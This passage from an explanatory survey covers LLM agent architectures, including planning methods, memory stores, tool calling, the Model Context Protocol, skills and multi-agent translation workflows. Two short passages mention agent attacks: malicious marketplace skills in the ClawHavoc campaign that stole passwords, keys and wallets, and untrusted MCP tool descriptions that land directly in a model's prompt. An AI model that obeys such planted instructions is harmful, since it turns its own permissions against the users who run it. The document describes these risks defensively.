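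Loops can even lower scores on small tasks. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), which tested models on writing single methods, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for agent work scored 66.57 without an agent loop, 39.62 with a ten-step loop and 63.51 with 75 steps. A 7-billion-parameter version did better with the ten-step loop, 24.51 against 5.85, so the effect of a loop depends on the model as well as the task.

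Several newer systems combine the two approaches. *XFlow* (2026) adds a coded procedure to mini-SWE-agent and raises its score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%, a gain of twelve issues out of 500. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) adds a structured diagnosis stage. On SWE-bench Verified it scores 2.0 points higher than mini-SWE-agent and costs $0.43 per issue instead of $0.23, or about $10 for each additional issue solved. On the harder SWE-bench Pro it gains at least eight points for an extra $0.12 per issue, or about $1.50 for each additional issue solved. The added structure is much better value where the simple loop fails more often. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses fixed pipelines in training, and reports that having a model practise their separate steps first makes later agent training more stable and efficient.

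### Whether to start with one call

Anthropic advised developers in 2024 to find the simplest solution possible, which may mean using no workflow or agent, and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. A single call is easy to try first and provides a baseline for judging later versions.

Critics can object that models now sustain much longer runs than they did in 2024. Zhang and colleagues chart steady growth in the length of the coding tasks that agents complete half the time. A single call is a poor way to start a repair across a dozen files, because what the model needs to read next depends on the code it has already seen. The meaning of "simplest" has also become less clear. Agentless makes fewer calls than an agent, but a programmer had to design each stage. Mini-SWE-agent is a very small program that makes dozens of calls, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites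 a score of about 74% for it on SWE-bench Verified. The same study hypothesizes that success levels off as a harness becomes more complex.

However, agents that run for longer do not necessarily solve more tasks. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gave 15 agents up to eight hours per task to find and fix bugs in interactive software. The best, Grok 4.6, passed 59.0% of the tasks and took an average of 12 minutes per task, while Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5% and took 102 minutes. Agents still struggle with more open-ended work. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gave agents whole projects without any bug reports, and the best agent fixed only 4.7% of 4,068 known bugs, mostly because the agents did not find the others.

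Anthropic's advice therefore still holds when everything the model needs fits into the prompt, as with the indemnity clause once someone has added the approved terms. When the model must find what it needs as it works, a small loop with few tools is the better starting point. Fixed steps are worth adding when a check must never be skipped.

Small trials are weak evidence that a more expensive design is better. Srinivasan and Menzies compared two runs on 48 software issues, one costing $34.16 and the other $170.78. The more expensive run solved seven more issues, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because larger trials cost more, Srinivasan and Menzies recommend successive halving, which gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the worse half and repeats. In their simulations on past SWE-bench results, this method cost 6.6% as much as testing every agent on every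 task, and it usually found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best. That figure assumes the developer knows the cost of each task beforehand; otherwise the saving is smaller.

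## Planning, memory and tool use

The simplest agents that repair software consist of a model, a few tools and a history that grows with each step. Surveys usually describe agents as having separate components for planning, memory and tool use. Their lists of components differ, and mostly record what researchers have built, which is weak evidence of what an agent needs. A buyer or regulator who relies on such a list may wrongly conclude that a system without one of the components isn't an agent.

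### Where the lists come from

Weng (2023) described an LLM agent as a model, the agent's "brain", supported by planning, memory and tool use. The blog post appeared in June 2023, when demonstration programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI were new. The agent plans by breaking a task into smaller goals and reviewing earlier steps, keeps information in the prompt or in an outside store, and uses tools to get facts and abilities the model lacks. Yang and colleagues organised their January 2026 survey around the same three components.

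Other accounts from 2023 divide an agent into different components. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) lists profile, memory, planning and action. The profile is the role that the prompt describes, such as a programmer or an outgoing person. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) lists only brain, perception and action, and puts memory and planning in the brain. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) takes its scheme from older programs modelled on theories of the human mind, and describes an agent by its memories, the actions it can take and its procedure for choosing among them. More recently, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Weng's three components and added reasoning.

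| Function | Weng | Wang, Ma and colleagues | *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* | *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a role | | Profile | | | |
| Taking in images, sound or text | | | Perception | Grounding | |
| Reasoning | Planning | Planning | Brain | Reasoning actions | Reasoning |
| Choosing steps | Planning | Planning | Brain | Decision procedure | Planning |
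| Keeping information | Memory | Memory | Brain | Memory, with retrieval and learning actions | Memory |
| Acting on the outside world | Tool use | Action | Action | Grounding | Tool use |

The surveys differ partly because they cover different systems. Wang, Ma and colleagues include simulations of human society, which need simulated people of different ages, jobs and temperaments. In one study they describe, researchers gave GPT-3 the demographic backgrounds of respondents to a US election survey to see whether the model's answers matched theirs. A profile is essential for that kind of study, while an agent that translates contracts needs at most a line about its role. Perception also matters more for a robot than for a program that reads only text.

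Researchers also draw the boundaries between components differently. In *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) count memory as one of five categories of planning methods, alongside task decomposition, plan selection, external modules and reflection. Yang and colleagues accept that their categories overlap, since memory can store plans and planning includes deciding when to call a tool. Qi and colleagues define reasoning and planning as separate functions in their formal model, but a single call to a language model can do both.

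The field hasn't settled on one list of agent components. *From Language to Action* (2025) still lists profile, memory, planning and action, while Bădică and colleagues add perception, communication and learning. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* states that not every study uses every component.

### Planning before the first action

One way to plan is to divide the whole task before doing any of it. HuggingGPT, a 2023 system that Weng describes, asks a model for a list of tasks, each with a type, an ID, its inputs and the IDs of the tasks it depends on. It then chooses a specialised model for each task, runs them and has the language model summarise the results. For the supply contract, such a list might be:

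| ID | Task | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extract the defined terms | |
| 2 | Look them up in the termbase | 1 |
| 3 | Translate the clauses | 2 |
| 4 | Check the terms in the translation | 2, 3 |

A person can read this plan before anything happens, and software can run tasks at the same time if neither depends on the other.

A model can also pass the planning to a classical planner, an older kind of program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In a method called LLM+P, the model translates the problem into a formal language that states what each action requires and changes, and then translates the planner's result back into ordinary language. The planner is much more reliable than a model at finding a valid sequence, but only if the formal description is right. Such descriptions are unlikely to exist for a task like contract translation. Weng notes that they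 are common in some robotics work but rare in many other fields.

A plan made in advance can fail because it relies on guesses about what will come up during the work. The four-task plan, for example, has no step for choosing between the Spanish and Mexican terms for "loss". Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that planning without feedback suits simple tasks with few steps, and that longer tasks need plans that change in response to results.

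### Thinking between actions

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is the best-known method for changing a plan along the way. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from an agent that chooses each action from a set A, such as the searches it can run. They enlarged the set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L contains every possible piece of text. When the model chooses from L, it writes a "thought". A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only lengthens the context c for the next choice:

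c_(t+1) = (c_t, â_t)

where â_t is the thought. A run on the indemnity clause could look like this, if the agent also has a tool for searching the rest of the contract.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| "Loss" may have an approved translation. | search_termbase("loss") | "pérdida" (Spain), "menoscabo" (Mexico) |
| The right term depends on the governing law. | search_contract("governing law") | Clause 24: the laws of Mexico |
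| Use the Mexican term. | save_draft("El Proveedor indemnizará al Cliente por cualquier menoscabo causado por la entrega tardía.") | Saved |

The model added the search for the governing law because the termbase had returned two entries.

Yao and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM-540B, which they prompted with a few example runs written by people. For questions about facts, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly. HotpotQA has questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, Fever has claims to check, ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

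| Prompt | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld (best prompt) | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | | |
| Thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 | | |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

Adding thoughts to actions improved results in all four tests, by far the most in the household game. On HotpotQA, though, ReAct did slightly worse than thoughts alone, which involved no search. In a sample of failed runs that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with thoughts alone and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors (47% of its failures against 16%), often by repeating the same step. Another 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The best result on HotpotQA, 35.1%, came from a system that tried ReAct first and, if it had no answer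 after seven steps, took a majority vote among answers reached by thoughts alone.

It is less clear that the thoughts themselves cause the improvement. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) repeated the household game with four newer models and moved all the thoughts in the examples to the beginning. The success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3% for GPT-4 and also rose for two versions of GPT-3.5, but it fell from 56.6% to 50% for Claude Opus. They then replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. GPT-4 succeeded 36.6% of the time with this phrase, which was better than with ReAct's thoughts, while Claude Opus dropped to 30%.

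Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence, which is true of the three GPT models but clearly not of Claude Opus. Their more important finding may be that success fell sharply when the examples showed a different chore from the one the model had to do. In ReAct's original prompts, the two always matched. These findings are not evidence against alternating between acting and observing, because the experiment moved or replaced only the thoughts, and the model still saw the result of each action before choosing the next.

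### Search and second attempts

An agent can also consider several next steps before it takes one. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* divides this into proposing options, evaluating them and selecting one, and notes that most agents at the time proposed only a single action and took it. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, does all three. It generates several reasoning steps, has a model judge them, continues from the promising ones and backtracks if they fail.

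Search gets expensive quickly. With three options at each of four steps, a complete tree has

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

steps to generate and judge. If the program keeps only the best two at each level, the number falls to 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21, but it may discard a weak-looking start that would have led to the best answer. Search also requires steps that the agent can take back. A translator model can compare "indemnizará" with "se obliga a indemnizar" and drop one at no cost, but it can't explore what happens if it emails the customer each version. Early demonstrations mostly used puzzles, such as combining four numbers to make 24, in which every step is reversible.

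Reflexion, also from 2023, has the model restart a failed task with written notes on its earlier attempts. In Weng's account, a simple rule stops a run that takes too long or keeps repeating an action with the same result. The model then writes down what went wrong, and up to three of these notes go into the prompt for later attempts. After a failed term check, the note might be "look up every noun phrase before drafting". Asking a model to reread its answer often makes good answers worse, but Reflexion also gets an outside signal of success or failure. The method requires a task that can be restarted and a signal that is accurate.

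Whether an agent must plan depends on what counts as planning. Bent's minimum conditions require planning as part of goal-directed behaviour. If planning just means choosing the next step toward a goal, every agent in the narrow sense does it. But a separate planning component is optional. The actions-only version of ReAct produced no written plan or reasoning but still solved 45% of the household tasks with its best prompt. SayCan, a kitchen robot system from 2022, only scored each of 551 fixed skills by how useful and feasible it was at that moment.

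### What memory holds

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply whatever a later step needs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* sorts this information into four types and takes their names from psychology.

| Type | What it holds | Example for the contract agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Information for the current decision | The clause, the latest draft and the failed check |
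| Episodic | Past events | A lawyer rejected "retraso en la entrega" in March |
| Semantic | Facts | "Late delivery" is "entrega tardía" |
| Procedural | Ways of doing things | The agent's code, the model's parameters and saved procedures |

The simplest memory is the complete running history, which needs no design but grows with each step. A summary is shorter but may leave out a detail that matters later. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which long records require more processing and heavily compressed ones can cause wrong decisions.

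Retrieval avoids some of this by keeping records outside the prompt and fetching only a few. The usual method turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then compares the current task's embedding with the stored ones. Exact comparison is slow for large stores, so most systems use much faster approximate methods that occasionally miss the best match.

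Similarity isn't the only possible criterion. Wang, Ma and colleagues sum up the usual ones in a formula:

m* = arg max [α × recency(q, m) + β × relevance(q, m) + γ × importance(m)]

Here q is the current task, m is a memory, and α, β and γ are weights. Many systems set α and γ to zero and use only relevance. Generative Agents, a simulated community of characters, gave all three terms equal weight.

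Suppose the contract agent is translating "late delivery" and has two memories. The lawyer's correction from March scores 0.1 for recency, 0.9 for relevance and 0.8 for importance. A note from yesterday about a misnamed file scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. With equal weights, the correction ranks first, with a total of 1.8 against 1.2. If a developer triples the weight on recency, the file note ranks first, with 3.0 against 2.0, and the agent repeats the mistake from March even though the correction is still in its store.

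Systems also need rules for adding and deleting memories. Storing every success fills memory with near-duplicates, so GITM, an agent that plays Minecraft, waits until it has five successful action sequences for the same subgoal and has a model merge them into one. RET-LLM overwrites the oldest entries when its store is full, and ChatDB deletes entries when a user tells it to. Deleting the oldest entry is easy to implement but risky for contracts, because the approved terms may well be among the first things the agent stored.

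### A translation system with four memories

*DelTA* shows what each kind of memory contributes to a long translation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built the system after an experiment in which GPT-3.5 translated twelve English talks into Chinese. When the model received one sentence per call, it left nothing out but often translated the same name in different ways. With fifty sentences per call, it was much more consistent but left out ten sentences.

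They measured consistency as the share of repeated names that keep their first translation:

LTCR-1 = (later occurrences translated like the first) / (all later occurrences)

If a company's name occurs five times in a contract and a court's name three times, there are 4 + 2 = 6 occurrences after the first of each. If five of those six match the first translation of the same name, the score is 83%. The measure doesn't check whether the first translation was right.

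DelTA translates one sentence at a time and keeps four stores.

| Store | What DelTA writes | What it fetches | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper noun records | Each new name with its first translation | Names that occur in the current sentence | Nothing |
| Bilingual summary | A summary of the source and one of the translation, updated every 20 sentences | Both summaries | Details lost in each update |
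| Long-term memory | The last 20 sentences with their translations | The two most relevant pairs, which a model picks | Anything older |
| Short-term memory | The last three sentences with their translations | All three pairs | Anything older |

The "long-term" store holds just twenty sentences, and only the name records and the summaries reach back to the start of the document.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested DelTA with four models on translation between English and four other languages. The table shows averages over the models, with COMET on a scale of 0 to 100. The only memory in the "previous three sentences" version is a short running history.

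| Method | Consistency, from English | COMET, from English | Consistency, into English | COMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence alone | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Previous three sentences | 79.0 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| DelTA | 81.6 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

The paper's headline gains, of up to 4.58 points in consistency and 3.16 in COMET, are over translating each sentence alone. Compared with using the short history, the gains are about 2.6 points in consistency and 1.4 in COMET when translating from English, and about 1.7 and 0.6 when translating into English. Three-quarters of the COMET gain from English comes from a single model, Qwen2-72B. The short history, which is the simplest form of memory, therefore gives more than half of the improvement in COMET.

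Consistency depends more on the specialized memory stores. In an English-to-Chinese test with GPT-3.5 that added the memory components one at a time, short-term memory raised the COMET quality score from 83.8 to 84.5 but lowered consistency from 80.3 to 77.9. Adding the summaries and the long-term store brought consistency up to 82.5. The name records, a simple bilingual dictionary that the system fills in as it goes, were the most useful store for consistency, raising it to 86.4 without any gain in COMET.

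The benefit also depends on the text. On Chinese web novels, which are full of names, DelTA raised one small model's consistency from 37% to 85.5%. From English to German, it gained only 1.4 points with GPT-3.5, since German can usually copy an English name unchanged. Spanish can too, so storing names would help little with the supply contract. Storing defined terms such as "late delivery" would be more useful, provided someone checks the first translation of each, because DelTA reuses it even when it is wrong.

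This memory takes many model calls to run. For each sentence, DelTA calls a model once to pick relevant pairs, once to translate and once to extract names. It makes four more calls every twenty sentences for the summaries, for an average of 3.2 calls per sentence. Wang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the long running time and suggest using ordinary software for some of these jobs. They used models from 2024, and current models take in far longer texts, so the gain over putting the whole contract in one prompt may now be smaller.

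The DelTA paper calls its system a "translation agent", but the code fixes every step, including when to write to each memory store. By the control-flow definition, DelTA is therefore a fixed workflow, even though it has long-term memory. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* classes ReAct and Tree of Thoughts as agents but records no long-term memory for either. Long-term memory is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be an agent.

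A running history is harder to do without, since a model can't respond to the result of its last action unless that result is in its input. Willison counts this history as memory and leaves long-term storage to optional tools. The contract agent might have one tool that saves a note and another that searches old notes. The model then controls what is saved and retrieved, whereas in DelTA a programmer decided. Willison's answer is convincing for an agent that handles one contract at a time. An assistant that has to remember a customer's preferences for months does need long-term storage, but that need comes from its particular job, so a definition of "agent" need not include it. The distinction between running history and long-term storage matters in practice when an official definition requires memory, as China's 2026 guideline does.

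### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call begins with a description in the prompt. For the termbase it might be:

```
{"name": "search_termbase",
 "description": "Find the approved Spanish for an English term",
 "inputs": {"term": "text", "law": "Spain or Mexico"}}
```

When the model needs the tool, it writes a request in the agreed format, usually JSON, a simple notation for structured data:

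```
{"name": "search_termbase",
 "inputs": {"term": "late delivery", "law": "Mexico"}}
```

At this point the tool hasn't run. The harness reads the request, checks that the tool exists and that the inputs are valid, and may ask a person for permission. It then runs the search and adds the result to the history:

```
{"approved": "entrega tardía"}
```

After a search, the model reads the results on its next call and can answer, search again or use another tool. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* that a developer can add a tool just by adding its description. But these descriptions take up space, and fifty of them at 200 tokens each would use 10,000 tokens before the task begins.

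Each tool call involves several decisions that can go wrong. API-Bank, a 2023 test with 53 tools, checks whether the model identifies when it needs a tool, picks the right one with the right inputs, and detects when the result isn't good enough. Because there are many tools, the model first searches for a suitable one and then reads its documentation. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to use a calculator. The calculator was reliable, but the model often failed to extract the right numbers from word problems.

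Good tools can make a large difference in specialised work. ChemCrow gives a language model 13 expert-designed chemistry tools. When another language model graded the answers, ChemCrow and GPT-4 alone scored about the same, but human chemists rated ChemCrow far higher. Weng suggests that the grading model lacked the expertise to recognise the errors. A company could have the same problem if it uses one model to check Spanish contracts written by another.

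Tool use is arguably more essential to an agent than a separate planner or long-term memory. Willison's definition requires it, and Bent's requires some effect on the environment. Wang, Ma and colleagues are less strict and count the use of a model's internal knowledge as a kind of action. Tree of Thoughts is more naturally called a search method than an agent, although the model's judgments affect which branch comes next. Its only external action is to submit the final answer, so it learns nothing from its environment until the task is over.

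### The Model Context Protocol

Tools from different suppliers used to need separate connecting code for each application. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide a common format. A supplier wraps its tools in a program called an MCP server, and any harness that follows the protocol can use them:

1. The harness asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns the name, description and input format of each tool.
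3. The harness passes these descriptions to the model.
4. When the model requests a tool, the harness forwards the request, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

Five applications that each connect to twenty suppliers need 5 × 20 = 100 separate connectors. If they share a protocol, each application and each supplier implements it once, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. Bădică and colleagues fairly describe MCP as a clean, standard way to reach tools. But it doesn't improve the model's choice of tool or make a tool safe, and a tool description written by an untrustworthy supplier goes straight into the prompt.

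MCP connects agents to tools and data, while other protocols connect agents to one another. After comparing nine protocols, Sander and colleagues expect short-term pressure for a single standard that covers both uses. They think layered protocols are more likely in the long run, because no single design can be the most versatile, the most efficient and the easiest to adopt at once.

### Skills

A tool performs one operation. A skill is a reusable procedure that may use several tools. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define it as

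S = (C, π, T, R)

| Part | Meaning | Example: translating supply contracts |
|---|---|---|
| C | When the skill applies | The source is an English supply contract and the target language is Spanish |
| π | What to do | Find the governing law, look up the terms, draft, check |
| T | When to stop | The check finds no errors, or three attempts have failed |
| R | How to call it | A name, the file as input and the Spanish file as output |

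A skill's procedure π can consist of written instructions, program code or both. An agent keeps a skill after the task ends, unlike a plan, and can execute it, unlike a stored fact. Skills fall under both memory and tool use in Weng's list, another sign that the categories are loose. In Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, the model writes new skills as code and saves those that work. A skill for fighting zombies can call a simpler one for making a stone sword.

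Skills help mainly when people have checked them. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a 2026 test in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the models wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. A small model with curated skills sometimes beat a larger one without them. Self-written skills may do poorly because a procedure that worked once can depend on details of that case. For example, a model that translated a single Mexican contract might save a rule that "loss" is always "menoscabo", which would be wrong for every contract under Spanish law.

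Skills written by strangers are also a security risk. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a large marketplace for agents and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A company that downloads a translation skill is running someone else's instructions with its own agent's permissions, so it has as much reason to check the source as it does with any other software.

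### From the harness into the model

Several functions that programmers used to build around a model are now partly the result of training.

| Function | Built around the model | Trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Prompts with handwritten thoughts | DeepSeek-R1 learned long reasoning by reinforcement learning |
| Search over alternatives | Code that builds and prunes a tree | CPO trains a model on the better and worse steps from a tree search |
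| Managing memory | Rules for adding, merging and deleting | Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach these decisions |
| Requesting tools | Example calls in the prompt | Developers train models on tool calls |
| Running tools, storing files, enforcing limits | Harness code | |

In 2022, Yao and colleagues trained PaLM models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, and the 8-billion-parameter version outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter version. Qi and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, learned to check its own work and return to earlier steps from rewards alone. CPO aims to match the quality of a tree search without running one for each new question. Yang and colleagues describe reward schemes that can reduce costs by teaching agents to call tools less often.

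These examples come from surveys that collect individual methods, so they don't show how much planning or memory code developers have removed. The success of very small harnesses in software repair also suggests that training can replace some of this code, but better models could explain that success without any special training for agents. Training also can't replace the functions in the last row of the table. A model can learn when to search the termbase, but a program still has to run the search, save the draft and stop the run after twenty turns.

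Yang and colleagues contrast readable text with newer kinds of memory that keep experience in a network's internal states or parameters. The newer kinds can reduce the need to reread a long history, but they are harder for people checking the agent's work to inspect and edit. For example, if an agent keeps writing "menoscabo" in contracts under Spanish law, a lawyer can find and correct the faulty note in a text store, but has no such entry to correct if the habit is in the parameters.

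## Classes of multi-agent architecture, with translation as the example

Researchers who translate with several model calls often describe the system as a team, with a translator, an editor and a proofreader. These systems are hard to classify, partly because researchers disagree about how many agents each one contains. Also, one of the two usual classifications describes the order of the work, while the other describes which agents may send messages to which others.

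### Counting the agents

Kim and colleagues distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by the number of separate places where reasoning happens. In a single-agent system, one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, however many tools it uses. Self-criticism doesn't add an agent, because the same loop produces both the answer and the criticism. A multi-agent system has at least two agents, each with its own memory, which exchange information through messages, shared storage or an orchestrator.

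Many translation papers count role prompts instead. *Solving the Unsolvable* (Sin, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes its system for translating Hong Kong court judgments as multi-agent because it has a translator, an annotator and a proofreader, although GPT-3.5 Turbo plays all three roles. The two ways of counting can give opposite results for the indemnity clause.

| Set-up | Loci of reasoning | Role prompts |
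|---|---|---|
| One conversation: "translate", "list the errors", "correct them" | 1 | 1 |
| The same conversation, with "you are a translator", "you are a lawyer" and "you are an editor" added to the three requests | 1 | 3 |
| One call translates, and a separate call with no job title sees only the English and the draft and lists errors | 2 | 1 |

The phrase "one model instance" is ambiguous, because two calls to the same model with the same settings differ only in the text they receive. It is most sensibly read as one running history. On that reading, a reviewer is a second agent if it works from its own history, regardless of its label in the prompt.

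Kim and colleagues point out that agents with separate histories must compress what they know into messages, which loses information. Suppose a translator model finds that Mexican law governs the contract and therefore translates "loss" as "menoscabo". A reviewer that receives only the source sentence and its translation may wrongly change this to "pérdida". But the same reviewer won't be influenced by the translator's reasons for a bad choice. Neither effect occurs when the translator and reviewer are only job titles in a shared conversation.

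Most translation teams are not multi-agent in the strictest sense, even when their models have separate histories. In the formal definition that Kim and colleagues use, an agent's actions are tool calls, and most of the models in these teams have no tools to call. The teams are multi-agent only in the looser sense that text passes between several prompts.

### Five workflow patterns

Anthropic sorts workflows into five patterns according to how the calls depend on one another.

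| Pattern | Arrangement | Example with the supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call works on the previous call's output, and code may check the result in between | Extract the defined terms, translate, then polish |
| Routing | A first step classifies the input and sends it to one of several follow-ups | Send delivery addresses to a small model and indemnity clauses to a large one |
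| Parallelization | Several calls run at the same time and code combines their outputs | Translate the clauses separately, or ask three calls whether "shall" imposes a duty and take the majority |
| Orchestrator-workers | A model decides what the subtasks are, delegates them and combines the results | A model reads the contract and decides which annexes need separate research |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One call writes and another criticises, in a loop | A reviewer returns the draft until no duty has become an option |

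Chaining takes longer than a single call but makes each call's task easier. It suits tasks that divide cleanly into steps known beforehand. Running calls in parallel saves time. Three reviewers that take 10, 12 and 20 seconds finish in 20 seconds when run together, compared with 42 in sequence.

Routing is useful when a prompt that suits one kind of text harms another, but only if the classification is accurate. Suppose a general prompt translates 80% of clauses acceptably, a specialised prompt manages 90% of the clauses it was written for, and a clause sent to the wrong specialist comes out right only 60% of the time. If the router is right with probability a, routing beats the general prompt when

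90a + 60(1 − a) > 80

which means that a must exceed two-thirds. A router that confuses legal and commercial clauses almost half the time would do more harm than good.

Anthropic gives two signs that the evaluator-optimizer pattern suits a task: the model's output improves when a person explains what is wrong, and a model can provide that explanation itself. The second sign is harder to establish, especially for translation, where a reviewer model may object to a correct but unusual word.

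Developers can combine these patterns. In *Common workflow patterns for AI agents*, Anthropic reports that the sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer patterns cover the vast majority of the production systems it has worked on.

Briva-Iglesias applies the five patterns to translation and labels them "sequential" or "iterative". A sequential workflow runs tasks in a strict order. An iterative one may run several tasks at once and refines the results through back-and-forth adjustments. This definition of "iterative" combines two separate properties, since parallel calls need no back-and-forth, and a critic can send a draft back many times with no tasks running in parallel.

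The labels then fit Anthropic's descriptions poorly. Briva-Iglesias calls routing iterative, but a router classifies a text once and passes it on. The paper labels orchestrator-workers sequential, but the orchestrator chooses the subtasks after seeing the input, and several workers can run at the same time. "Sequential" suits the paper's example, in which an orchestrator splits a contract into clauses, translators translate them, reviewers check them and an editor combines everything. But those stages are fixed in advance, so the example is closer to a chain with parallel steps.

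Briva-Iglesias is partly right to class the four-role legal pilot as parallelization, but only the adequacy and fluency reviewers work in parallel. They can't start until the translator finishes, and the editor has to wait for both of them.

### Four topologies

A topology specifies which agents may send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. In the table, each sender-recipient pair counts as one message, assuming four workers plus an aggregator or orchestrator if the topology has one.

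| Topology | Permitted links | Messages per round, 4 workers | Messages per round, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker to an aggregator | 4 | 10 |
| Centralized | Orchestrator to each worker and back | 8 | 20 |
| Decentralized | Every agent to every other | 12 | 90 |
| Hybrid | The centralized links plus some between workers | 10 to 20 | 22 to 110 |

With n workers, an independent system sends n messages, a centralized one 2n and a decentralized one n(n − 1). The lower figure for the hybrid assumes that one pair of workers exchanges messages, and the higher figure assumes that every pair does. The formal definition of the centralized topology lists only links from the orchestrator to the workers, but in the accompanying description the workers also pass their findings back, so the table counts both directions.

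Kim and colleagues instead count n exchanges per round, four in this case, for both the centralized and the decentralized system. That is reasonable if each agent in a debate posts one message that everyone reads, but every reader still has to process the text. If four agents each post 300 tokens and read the other three posts, together they read 12 × 300 = 3,600 tokens per round. Counting links is therefore the better guide to how many tokens a debate uses.

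The number of model calls depends on how many steps each agent takes per round. With four agents, five steps each and three rounds, a debate needs about 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 calls. A centralized system needs about three more for the orchestrator. Kim and colleagues measured an overhead, relative to a single agent, of 58% for independent systems, 263% for decentralized systems, 285% for centralized systems and 515% for hybrid systems.

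Debate is the usual form of decentralized system. The agents answer, read one another's answers and revise for a set number of rounds or until they agree. Many published "debates" are hybrids because a judge decides the outcome. For example, in *TACTIC*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system for grading translations in which agents debate four categories of error before a final judgment. They fairly object that the debate and judgment add considerable overhead.

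### How patterns and topologies cross

The patterns describe the order of the work and who decides it, and the topologies describe the flow of messages. They correspond only partly.

| Pattern | Nearest topology |
|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | None of the four: the agents form a line, with three messages for four agents |
| Routing | Part of a centralized system: the router sends the text to one worker and gets nothing back |
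| Parallelization | Independent |
| Orchestrator-workers | Centralized |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One two-way link |
| No pattern | Decentralized, with three or more agents |

The lack of a category for chains is a serious gap when classifying translation systems, because chains are the most common design among them. The five patterns, in turn, don't include a debate among equals. With only two agents, centralized and decentralized structures are identical because both consist of one connected pair, so a writer and a critic are better described by which of them can end the exchange.

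Different patterns can also have identical links. Anthropic acknowledges that orchestrator-workers looks like parallelization on a diagram. The difference is whether a model or a programmer chooses the subtasks, and the message log of one run might not be enough to tell which.

Systems also differ in how they combine results. In the independent systems that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joins the workers' outputs without comparing them, whereas Anthropic's version of parallelization includes majority voting. Kim and colleagues treat the method of combining results as part of an "orchestration policy", separate from the topology, which also covers whether an orchestrator can overrule a worker, whether memory lasts between rounds and when the work stops. Systems with the same topology can therefore behave very differently.

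### A translation company with editors and critics

TransAgents simulates a translation company to translate long novels. In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to write 30 profiles for each role, including details such as nationality, education and rate per word. A chief executive agent picks a Senior Editor from these profiles, and together they pick the rest of the team. The chief executive sometimes chose an editor who didn't have the necessary languages. The researchers therefore added a "ghost agent" that prompts it to reconsider, though filtering the profiles by language with a line of code would have been simpler.

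The editors then write guidelines for the book: a glossary, a summary, and notes on tone, style and intended readers. For the glossary, the Junior Editor lists as many terms as possible and the Senior Editor removes the generic ones. Every later prompt includes these guidelines, so they serve as the team's shared memory.

Each chapter goes through translation, localization (adapting cultural references for the new readers) and proofreading. The three stages use the same procedure, with an action role, a critique role and a judgment role:

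1. The action agent, for example the Translator, writes a version.
2. The Junior Editor criticises it.
3. The action agent writes a second version and may accept or reject the criticism.
4. The Junior Editor criticises the second version.
5. The Senior Editor reads the instructions and the second version, without the discussion, and decides whether it is good enough.

Wu and colleagues limited each stage to two rounds. In their published pseudocode, the Senior Editor gives its first verdict at the end of the second round, when the stage ends regardless, so neither that verdict nor the second critique can change the text. The verdict matters only if the limit is higher, and they found that further rounds improved the translation very little. The Senior Editor has more influence in the final review, which can send a chapter through the stages again.

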